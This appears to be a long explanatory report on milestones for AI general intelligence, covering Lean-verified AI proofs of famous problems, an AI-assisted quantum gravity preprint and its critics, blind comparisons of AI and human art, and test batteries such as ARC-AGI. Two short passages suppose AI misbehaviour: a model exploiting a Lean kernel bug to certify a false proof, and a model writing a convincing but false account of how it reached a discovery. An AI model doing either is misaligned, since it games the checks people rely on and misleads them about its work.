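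That makes his answer in Berlin surprising, since solving quantum gravity sounds like such a criterion. The story reconciles the two. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations. The solution would be evidence of ability, and the story would be evidence that the model had found a problem, guessed at explanations and criticized them. In the Sana interview he is stricter, saying that the sign of AGI would be a published theory of what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it, rather than anything in the machine.

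A language model that has read hundreds of scientists' memoirs could easily write a convincing account of how it made a discovery, even if the account were false. Testers would have to compare the account with a record of what the model tried, in what order, and what it abandoned.

Windows Central raises the common objection that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. This objection would be weaker for a model that millions of people already used for other work.

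### How Lean checks a proof

In 2026, several AI systems solved famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but none has solved quantum gravity. The usual tool for checking is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code. A small program at its core, the kernel, tests whether each step follows logically from earlier ones, back to a few axioms. Lean proofs are usually much longer than paper proofs because they can't skip steps that readers would find obvious.

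Mathematicians were using Lean before language models could do research. In 2019 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, finished a proof so convoluted that he wasn't sure it was right. He asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been promoting Lean among mathematicians, whether people could type the proof into it (Quanta Magazine, 2021). By the summer of 2021 volunteers had confirmed the part that worried him most. Volunteers also maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that later proofs can use. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), two of Lean's developers, Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, set up a nonprofit in 2023 to support the language, with gifts that included $5 million from a Simons charity.

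Lean suits AI systems because it catches their mistakes automatically. If a model gets each step of a proof right 99.9% of the time, a 1,000-step proof would be free of errors only 37% of the time, and a reader would have to check every step to find out. Lean identifies the step that failed, so the model can try again.

A checker also makes a low success rate useful. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500. Without a checker, someone would have to find the few good proofs among hundreds of bad ones that look much the same. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for every proof the checker accepts, much as AlphaGo learned from who won each game.

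### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI wrote the entire result in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he had made with Levent Alpöge. They also used Lean, and they built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun.

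Two months later Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, roughly one integer in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by imagining that each integer x is prime by chance with probability 1/ln x. The actual number of primes up to n should then stay about as close to the expected number as chance would allow, with an error not much larger than the square root of n. Up to a million, for example, the expected number is about 78,630 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is about 130, while the square root of a million is 1,000.

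The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes. The zeros are the inputs at which the function equals zero. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann guessed that all of them, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2 and so lie on a single line. According to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians wouldn't attempt a proof because they expected to waste their time. Staff at Anthropic gave the problem to Claude earlier in 2026. Claude failed to solve it, but Anthropic reports that it extended an existing result about the zeros, wrote a paper on this, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. AI then proved that every nontrivial zero lies within 3/8 of the line, which Aaronson says already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

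Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the full proof on 20 November in a four-page note. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean*, points out that no paper accompanied it. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude and released it only as 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

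Also in November, an AI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers by almost the same formula as the determinant. The determinant is easy to compute even for large tables, but the theorem means that no similarly short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

### What a computer check leaves to people

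*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions to ask about any such proof, which Buzzard posted eight days before Alpöge's announcement. The questions are whether the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the day after its release.

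Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, also found no errors, so a false proof would have had to get past both kernels. The second check matters because Lean's kernel has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could use such a bug to prove something false.

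A kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so a person who understands number theory has to read the few lines that state the theorem and check that they mean what was intended. Nobody has to read the other 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true. Aaronson notes that several AI results had needed to be retracted by late November, but none that had a Lean certificate.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo set out a proof of the same hypothesis by the older method, writing it by hand. Anyone with the training could read it, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems.

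### A solution without an explanation

If the problem in Altman's test had been the Riemann hypothesis, Claude would have met only the requirement to solve it. Anthropic and Alpöge chose the problem, and nobody yet has a full account of how the proof works. Alpöge says that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

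Rubinstein has started a shorter guide with the help of Claude and two other AI tools. His 265-page second draft covers only the original hypothesis, which it derives from a single inequality about a sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in ordinary mathematical language but proves none of them outright, so readers must consult the Lean code to see why they hold. A shortened version of the code appeared on 25 November. The explanation may therefore come in stages, though Aaronson expects it to take years before mathematicians can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves".

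A theorem can thus have a computer-checked proof without an explanation of why it is true, or the reverse. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and specialists understood his argument long before anyone had checked it by computer. Buzzard had a five-year grant to write a proof in Lean. Dozens of Claude agents then wrote one in 11 days, in 13 million lines. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it…*, he said we learned nothing about mathematics from this, but a lot about what computers can now formalize. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did establish something new in mathematics, that the hypothesis is true, but so far it explains very little about why.

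How much the missing explanation matters depends on what the milestone is for. It makes no difference to someone who wants to know whether AI can prove theorems that the best mathematicians could not. It matters little under economic definitions of AGI, since people can rely on a proven theorem without understanding the proof. It is crucial to Deutsch, because a certificate is an output and he wants evidence of what produced it.

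A system that writes an unreadable proof may still understand it. People sometimes explain good ideas badly, and 250,000 pages might contain a simple idea. Testers could look for it by asking the model to prove a related theorem by the same method, or to say which step would fail without one of the assumptions. A system that had grasped the idea should manage this with a small fraction of the original effort, while one that had assembled the proof piece by piece might have to start almost from the beginning.

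### What the people contributed

Alpöge, an expert in the subject, repeatedly guided Claude during the months it took to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In an article that Torres summarizes, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts this with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Lean code can't show which ideas were Alpöge's, because it records only the logical steps of the proof.

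Claude also drew on a great deal of earlier work. Filippo Nuccio, another number theorist, says the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human mathematicians built that theory, posed the problem and wrote the Mathlib definitions that let a computer recognize a solution. The achievement is no less real for that, since human researchers rely on their predecessors too. Alpöge's guidance is different, because the milestone is supposed to measure what a system can do, and this result shows what Claude and an excellent number theorist can do together. The credit belongs largely to Claude if Alpöge mostly told it to keep going, but if he recognized which of its many ideas was worth months of work, he supplied the judgment that Shalyt and colleagues think current models lack.

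### An attempt at quantum gravity

In the week after the Riemann announcement, a preprint appeared on quantum gravity, Altman's test problem. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026) is by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford. Faisal (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* that he also works on OpenAI's reasoning team. Chandrasekaran writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs in back-and-forth collaboration with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens.

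Physicists usually turn a classical theory into a quantum one by allowing its quantities to fluctuate. For gravity, they normally start from a fixed spacetime and treat small ripples in it as particles called gravitons. This works for rough calculations, but more precise ones give infinities that physicists could remove only by measuring infinitely many new constants. The method also assumes a fixed background, whereas in general relativity spacetime itself changes.

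Chandrasekaran tries to do without a background. He considers a causal diamond, the finite region of events that can receive a signal from one event and send a signal to a later one. Its boundary is two cones of light rays, one spreading out from the first event and one converging on the later event, which meet in a closed surface. Einstein's theory puts conditions on the starting data, and these are unusually easy to solve on light cones. Chandrasekaran solves them first, then applies quantum theory to what remains.

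He measures the diamond with a "gravitational clock", which records how far a light ray travels from near the starting event to the surface where the cones meet. He argues that if this reading has an upper limit, the region has only a finite number of independent quantum states. A coin has two such states, heads and tails, while an ordinary quantum field in a box has infinitely many. He uses the finite number to derive the known formula in which a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon. He also derives Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections.

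A theory that really did all this would be one of the great achievements of modern physics. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared the preprint, and it spread quickly online.

### The critics

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a competing approach to gravity, answers the title question of *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) with "not today". He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and thinks the classical part of the work looks sound, but he says the work comes nowhere near establishing a quantum theory of gravity.

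His main objection is to starting from a classical theory. In classical physics, multiplying two quantities gives the same result in either order, but in quantum physics it often doesn't. One classical formula can therefore lead to several conflicting quantum theories, none of which is guaranteed to reproduce general relativity at large scales. Solving Einstein's conditions before applying quantum theory may also produce a different theory from applying quantum theory first.

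Oppenheim then had a group of Claude agents list the obstacles to this kind of theory that physicists have described, and check the preprint against each. They found 21 and judged that Chandrasekaran solves one minor obstacle by a standard trick, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and leaves out the other seven. These numbers are less reliable than they look, because the agents decided what counted as a separate obstacle and Oppenheim did not check every detail. He did publish their work, however, and says he knows the subject well enough to be confident of the overall verdict.

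He also offers three checks that anyone can apply to a proposed theory of quantum gravity. One uses diffeomorphism invariance, the requirement that predictions not depend on how physicists label the points of space and time.

| Check | Oppenheim's assessment | What Chandrasekaran offers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it get black hole entropy by counting microscopic states? | No. It uses an older, indirect method and assumes the finiteness it needs to prove. | An argument that a region of limited size has finitely many states |
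| Is it diffeomorphism invariant? | It assumes this as an axiom without showing that the axioms are consistent. | A check that one possible violation vanishes, which holds for many different versions of the theory |
| Does it reduce to general relativity? | The argument depends on a quantum operator for energy that the preprint never constructs. | A derivation of Einstein's equations for states that start out nearly classical |

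Chandrasekaran's own list of open questions includes some of these doubts. He writes that two versions of his theory could agree at large scales and still predict different probabilities for the same measurement. In one simple case, he finds that solving the conditions before applying quantum theory gives the same results as solving them afterward, but he leaves the general case open. He also has not calculated how two gravitons scatter off each other, which he says would be an important test.

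Four days after the preprint appeared, Mogni (2026) published a more technical criticism, *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*. It addresses the claim that a region has finitely many states, which the entropy result depends on. Gravitational waves distort the bundle of light rays and increase the clock's reading. In quantum theory this distortion can never be exactly zero everywhere, and dividing a ray more finely adds more fluctuation to the total. Mogni proves that in a simplified version of the theory, the lowest possible reading eventually exceeds any limit as the divisions get finer. Limiting the clock's reading would then leave no states at all.

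The obvious repair is to subtract the fluctuations of empty space, as physicists often do. But then the distortion can count as negative, and the argument that limited the region's area no longer works. For a simplified clock of this kind, Mogni shows under certain assumptions that infinitely many states fit below any limit above the minimum. He leaves open whether the full theory avoids both problems, though he conjectures that the unsubtracted version does not. Chandrasekaran's last step rules out infinitely many states by cutting the region in two and gluing it back together. Mogni finds that this step requires a sum to be finite, which is true only if the number of states is finite. Oppenheim had raised the same objection more briefly.

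Chandrasekaran does not appear to have replied publicly. Faisal reports that physicists are split, but Mogni's comment raises a specific question for them to settle. A single suitable quantum state would disprove his conjecture.

### Fields with and without a mechanical check

Within a day of Alpöge's announcement, anyone with enough computing power could confirm that he was right. Oppenheim says physics has nothing like Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, and he expects more false alarms as AI makes it easy to produce papers that look like breakthroughs. He had to get help from other AI systems, and someone has to check their work too.

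Part of the gap between mathematics and physics could close. Whether Chandrasekaran's assumptions imply a finite number of states is a mathematical question, and Mogni's reply is also mathematical. Physicists could in principle write both in Lean, but they would first have to make every definition exact, which may take most of the effort in a new theory.

Lean could never confirm that the assumptions are true of the world. Experiments normally do that, but the effects of quantum gravity are expected to be far too small for any current instrument to detect. A theory could pass all of Oppenheim's checks and still be wrong, and several incompatible theories might pass. The test that Altman and Deutsch agreed on starts from the supposition that GPT-8 "really did solve it". Everyone knows what that means for the Riemann hypothesis, but physicists might argue for decades about what it means for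 quantum gravity. A persuasive story from the model would not make up for the lack of experimental evidence.

The difference also makes it hard to compare AI's abilities in the two fields. AI has achieved much more in mathematics than in fundamental physics, which could be because mathematics needs less of some general ability or because models can find their own mistakes there. A fairer comparison would use mathematical problems that have no precise statement, such as finding the right definition for a new kind of object. If models did as badly at those as at quantum gravity, the ability to check their work would be the more likely explanation for their success in mathematics.

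### Search and new ideas

Critics say these milestones reward search in well-posed problems. A theorem stated in Lean is a fixed goal, as checkmate is for a chess program, and Deutsch denies that pursuing a fixed goal is thinking. The objection explains why AI has progressed fastest where success is easiest to define, and why a company that can solve open problems in mathematics may not be able to automate a job such as managing a school.

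But the comparison with chess understates what a proof requires. A chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves, whereas someone looking for a proof can introduce any definition or intermediate claim at any point. Lean checks whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps complete the proof. Anyone who wants to prove a hard theorem therefore has to invent smaller goals and abandon those that don't help. Rubinstein's second kernel checked 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. Many come from existing libraries, but Claude and Alpöge had to come up with the rest. Deutsch writes that in real thinking, objectives are "created as part of the search", which fairly describes at least this part of the work.

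The proofs also very likely needed new ideas. Number theorists had known the standard techniques for decades without being able to combine them into a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that two number theorists, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, were soon discussing what the proof's new ideas could make possible elsewhere in the field. VP ≠ VNP is also a problem for the critics because a computer could not have proved it by searching for a single example, as it can with some conjectures. The theorem rules out every short method of computing the permanent, including methods nobody has thought of.

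It is still uncertain how deep the ideas are. By July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues had found no case of AI creating a new framework like calculus. Nuccio's description of the Riemann proof could fit either a new framework or an enormous combination of old ones. Mathematicians will be able to tell which it is once they can read the proof. The best sign of a new framework would be mathematicians starting to use it to solve their own problems.

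None of these proofs shows that an AI system can find a question worth asking. Riemann posed his in 1859, and the other two were famous long before anyone gave them to a model. Mathematicians could test this ability by asking systems for new conjectures, mixing them with conjectures by people, and recording which ones researchers choose to work on over the following years. Altman's test can't measure this ability in physics because he has already chosen the problem, even though he requires GPT-8 to explain why it decided to work on quantum gravity.

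## Blind comparisons with famous artists and writers

Nobody can check a painting the way Lean checks a proof, so people who treat art as a milestone for AI have to rely on what an audience thinks of the work.

Demis Hassabis is the most prominent person to name great artists as the standard for AGI. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that a system would have to "actually be Picasso or Mozart and create a completely new genre of art", and that "a pastiche of what's known" would not be enough. He thought the systems of the time were nowhere near that standard.

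Researchers have mostly tested something easier. In a blind comparison, judges see or hear unlabeled works by people and machines. Some experiments ask them to guess who made each work, so a judge who can't tell will be right about half the time. Others ask them to rate the works or choose between two. These methods can give different results, since a judge might recognize a machine's poem and still like it better. In music experiments, according to *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), researchers sometimes tell listeners the source or deliberately mislead them about it. This lets researchers measure how much listeners' opinions depend on who they think the composer is.

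The result also depends on which human work the program is compared with. A program that "beats Shakespeare" might have beaten his best sonnet, an obscure one, or a student's imitation.

### A computer's Bach

Simon and Newell forecast in the late 1950s that a computer would write music that critics admired. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard a keyboard piece by Bach and two in his style, one by the music theorist Steve Larson and one by Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program by the composer David Cope. The listeners thought the program's piece was the real Bach and Larson's was the computer's.

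Cope's program cut a composer's scores into short fragments, labeled the role each played, and recombined them into new pieces. It also looked for patterns that recur across a composer's works, which Cope called signatures, and kept them intact. Its imitation of Bach's style relied entirely on Bach's scores and Cope's rules, and it could only compose. As a test of general ability, the concert therefore produced a false positive. The concert was also a single event with three short pieces, and Cope was free to choose his program's best work.

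### Famous poets and occasional readers

The most widely reported comparison with famous writers is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry…* (Porter and Machery, 2024). Porter and Machery collected five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5, which was already an old model, for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five per poet, regardless of quality.

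In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by a single poet and five AI imitations. They identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they took the imitations for human work more often than the real poems. In the second, 696 other people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, using seven-point scales. Every AI poem scored higher for overall quality than every human one, by about one point on average. Originality was the only quality on which the AI poems had no clear advantage.

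About 90% of the participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. When they explained their guesses, they used the phrase "doesn't make sense" more often for the poems written by people. Porter and Machery suggest that such readers prefer simple poems, expect AI to write badly, and so conclude that a poem they like must be human. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found support for this in *Beauty Is Human*, where they reanalysed the answers of 230 people who had rated each poem before guessing its source. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person had written a poem for each extra point they gave it for quality.

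Ernest Davis read the whole collection and disagreed with the title. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he reports that nearly all the imitations use the same few rhyme schemes, even those of Walt Whitman, who mostly wrote without rhyme. A simple rule based on rhyme and stanza form identifies the source of about 88% of the poems. They are therefore quite easy to tell apart, but the participants didn't know what to look for. Davis expects that people who saw a few labelled examples first would score very high, although nobody has tested this.

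He also found that ChatGPT had copied some famous lines. One Chaucer imitation consists of the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, and one Dickinson imitation begins with a complete stanza of hers. Participants who judged these poems to be human were partly right. But the copying can't explain the higher ratings in the second experiment, because it used real poems by Chaucer and Dickinson and imitations of five other poets.

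The choice of poets may explain more. Davis calls the real poems "rather difficult and spiky", and most of the Chaucer was in Middle English. He thinks Robert Frost or Rudyard Kipling might have done better with the same readers. He agrees that people preferred the AI poems and considers this a reasonable taste, but he has no doubt that Whitman's are better.

### Trained readers and specially trained models

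The result can reverse if the readers are experts or if the model is prepared differently. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers received $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author. The 50 authors included the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux.

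GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o by continuing its training on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared unlabelled pairs of human and AI passages. No writer judged their own work.

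| Judges | How the AI learned the style | Closer to the author's style (odds ratio) | Better written (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers | Prompt with examples | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| General readers | Prompt with examples | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| MFA-trained readers | Fine-tuning | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Fine-tuning | 16.65 | 5.42 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the judges favoured the AI passages. The large ratios sound more dramatic than the percentages, since 16.65 corresponds to general readers picking the AI passage about 80% of the time. On writing quality, the trained readers picked the fine-tuned passages about 58% of the time.

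Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that trained readers dislike, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. General readers didn't mind these habits. They also hardly agreed with each other, so their overall verdict is an average of very different tastes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers' agreement on writing quality was about 0.1, while trained readers' was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones.

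In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons judges gave. Lay judges mostly praised passages for being clear and easy to follow, whereas the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner life of characters. Many of the 21 writers they interviewed lost confidence in their own judgment when they learned that they had preferred AI passages. Some decided that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it rather than the quality of the text. They may be right, but they adopted this view after learning what they had preferred, so it is hard to know how much disappointment influenced them.

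The experiment compared AI imitations of authors such as Han Kang and Annie Ernaux with imitations by talented graduates, not with the authors' own writing. A passage that beats a graduate's imitation might still lose to the author's own work. The human writers also had to give up their own voices, which creative writing programmes teach students to develop. The instructions specified the content, so neither side had to invent a story.

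The fine-tuned results are weaker evidence of general ability than the prompted ones. Each fine-tuned model specialized in one author, and the median cost of fine-tuning it and generating a novel's length of text was $81. François Chollet would attribute the resulting skill to the additional training data. The human writers had to learn each style from the 20 samples and whatever they had already read. When the prompted models had to do the same, trained readers strongly preferred the human passages.

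Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. Chakrabarty and colleagues note in a later version of their paper that 54% of the more than 86,000 readers who took a New York Times quiz in March 2026 preferred AI passages to human ones. The newspaper had asked an AI to choose strong pieces of existing writing and then write its own versions. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects that this let the AI, Claude, pick its own opponents, and that not all of them were especially good. *hot take problems with ai prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the quiz for calling a line by the novelist Cormac McCarthy clunky, and describes the line as perhaps the best sentence in the quiz.

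### Who chooses the works

In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers which of 50 pictures were by people. The 24 human works were well regarded and ranged from Renaissance paintings to digital art. People who make AI art supplied the other 26, and the organizer removed any with obvious defects such as malformed hands. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed the answers of 11,123 people and reported a median score of 60%.

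Six of the ten pictures that respondents most often named as their favourite were AI-made. Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture, and 80% of those people believed a human had made it. As with the poems, people tended to think that work they liked was made by a human. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time.

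These pictures were the best that skilled users could get from image generators, so the test gives little evidence of what the generators usually produce. Even if only one picture in 50 were good enough to hang beside a Renaissance painting, someone who generated 200 would almost certainly have one to submit. That person also supplies part of the artistic judgment by picking the best picture. Human artists throw away much of their work too, but they decide for themselves what to keep.

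How the AI's works are selected can decide the outcome. Porter and Machery cite an earlier experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which readers couldn't tell AI poems from human ones if a person had picked the best AI poems, but could if the researchers drew them at random. Porter and Machery kept the first five poems, a strict policy that makes their result more impressive. A fair test of a model as a complete artist would let it generate any number of works and then choose which to submit.

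It also matters which human works are used. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners heard one human song and one AI song and had to say which was which. When the researchers paired the songs at random, the listeners did no better than guessing. An ordinary recording is easier for AI to match than a famous one, and it is also a fairer comparison if the question is whether AI can do what a typical musician does.

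### Longer works

Most of these tests take a few minutes, whereas a reader may spend ten hours with a novel. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) gave 15 avid readers extracts of about 8,000 words from books in Japanese, Polish and French, each translated once by a professional and once by AI. The readers struggled to identify the AI version but still preferred the human one, and the quality of the AI translations varied more within a book. The sample is small, and the result understates how hard it is to write a novel, because the original author had already supplied the plot and characters.

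*The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) explains why plot is hard for a language model. A good turn in a story should surprise readers when it happens and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but it also makes sense of clues Jane Austen planted much earlier. A model that writes a story straight through produces the early chapters before it has worked out which later events they need to set up. Models do plan a little, for instance by picking a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it, but a chapter needs far more planning than that.

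Elkins acknowledges that outlines and repeated revision can help. Her laboratory's early results on complete AI-written novels suggest that the same model writes very different fiction depending on how people prompt it and organize the work. Claims about what a model can't write may therefore reflect how researchers prompted it rather than the model's limits. Novelists rarely write without revising, so a test that forbids revision wouldn't be a fair test of a model either.

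Blind comparisons can also mislead when judges read too few works. *StoryScope* (2026) compared 10,272 human stories with stories that five language models wrote from the same prompts. A classifier that used features such as plot and character, rather than wording, could separate human from AI stories with a score of about 94 out of 100. The five models made similar narrative choices, while the human stories were more unusual. A judge who reads only one pair of stories can't notice this pattern, but a reader who enjoys the first few AI stories might be tired of them by the twentieth.

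### Imitating a style and founding one

Even a perfect score in these experiments would not satisfy Hassabis, since they reward exactly the pastiche he excludes. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar line when she distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic metaphor does.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within the rules of an existing style. A jazz musician who improvises on a standard tune is exploring in this sense.
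- Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so that people can make works that were previously unthinkable. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he stopped organizing his music around a home key.

Cope's program combined fragments of Bach, and AlphaGo's move 37 was exploratory because the rules of Go stayed the same. Hassabis said at Stanford that AlphaGo's strategies were novel but that "there's more levels of creativity than that", according to the transcript by McDowell (2026). *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) reports his view that AI can already generate an image nobody has seen before. For Hassabis, true creativity would be forming a new concept that does more than extrapolate from what people know, which is close to Boden's third kind.

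In practice, it is hard to tell exploring a style from transforming it, because nobody has written down all of a style's rules. Mozart, for example, is famous mainly for what he did within forms that other composers had established, such as the symphony and opera. On a strict reading, he might not meet the standard that Hassabis uses him to illustrate.

Blind comparisons can also penalize an artist who founds a new style. When Picasso showed *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* to friends in 1907, most of them disliked it, and the public didn't see it until 1916. Historians now treat it as a crucial step towards cubism. A panel in 1907 would probably have preferred a competent imitation of Cézanne, whose style people had already learned to enjoy. An AI system that founded a genre might lose every blind comparison for years, and testers wouldn't immediately be able to distinguish its work from a failure.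 It would be better evidence if other artists adopted the style, preferably without knowing it came from an AI.

### The Lovelace test

In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test that doesn't depend on an audience. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. A system passes the Lovelace test if it produces something that its designers can't explain from its design, stored knowledge and basic functions, even with as much time as they need to study it. The system must also be able to repeat the process that led to the result, which rules out a fluke.

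Programs like Cope's fail the test, since he could trace each phrase to a fragment and a rule. The test works badly for neural networks, because their developers can explain how training works in general but usually can't explain why a model produced one metaphor rather than another. If only the detailed explanation counts, a model passes with almost any greeting-card verse. If the general one is enough, no trained model could pass, however original its work. In either case the result depends on how well people understand the system, and progress in interpreting neural networks could turn a pass into a failure without any change in the poems.

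The AGI Society included the Lovelace test in its review of GPT-6 Astra, but cited only evidence from earlier GPT models.

### Quality, fame and listening figures

Fame is a poor measure of quality. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without naming the poets. Davis quotes George Orwell's account, in which a sonnet by John Donne did badly, even though Donne was then at the height of his reputation, and some readers praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes. If readers can prefer Noyes to Donne, they may prefer an AI's poems to Shakespeare's only because the AI's are easier to read. Researchers could check this by including popular poems by humans as a third group.

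Names and labels sometimes affect ratings too. Porter and Machery found that people who thought all the poems were by AI rated them about 0.8 points lower than people who thought they were by famous poets. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out, the second group had heard that the authors were both human and well known, so part of the gap may be due to fame. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with short stories, "human" and "AI" labels made no reliable difference.

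An artist's reputation also depends on reaching an audience, which producing a lot of work doesn't guarantee. In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving almost 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On the busiest days they were more than half of all new uploads, but they made up only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI tracks would be less than half a percent of all streams.

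These figures don't prove that listeners dislike AI music. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, which keeps their audience small, and most human recordings also attract few listeners. The share of uploads mainly reflects how cheap the tracks are to make.

### Most artists would fail too

Very few painters have founded a style, and most people can't paint well. Failing to found a style is therefore weak evidence of whether a system matches a typical person, as is failing to rediscover relativity. The test suits only Hassabis's more demanding definition of AGI.

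However, comparing AI with a single artist is too generous to AI in one respect. A musician who never founds a genre may have written a few hundred songs, whereas AI systems produce more than 30 million tracks a year at Deezer's rate. If new genres arose by chance and one work in ten million started one, AI should have started several by now.

But most of those tracks weren't attempts at anything new. People usually ask a generator for a familiar style, and fraudsters have no reason to want an original one. A more useful experiment would give a system a long time to develop its own work, let it choose which pieces to discard, and ask it to justify its choices. Art students could do the same for comparison. Most students wouldn't found a new style either, but judges could see whether the system's work changed as much over time as the students' work did.

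## Test batteries for general ability

People can't infer much about a system's other abilities from its writing an admired poem or proving a theorem, so some researchers have tried to measure breadth of ability directly. They either set tasks so unfamiliar that nobody could have built a specialized system for them, or list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test each one.

### Puzzles that people find easy

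François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt to use unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might fill in enclosed shapes or reflect a pattern. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles shouldn't help. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, solvers need only the knowledge that children typically have before the age of four, such as a grasp of objects and very simple arithmetic.

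ARC Prize (2025) contrasts tasks that most people can do with benchmarks that test "PhD++" skills. A machine that can't do a task most people can do lacks some part of ordinary intelligence, while one that fails a doctoral exam may lack only skills that most people also lack.

The first version, released in 2019, remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winning program in a 2020 competition among 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of handwritten operations. Language models that answered immediately did badly regardless of size. Scores rose sharply only in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reasoned at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper by the benchmark's makers, says no other benchmark detected this change at the time.

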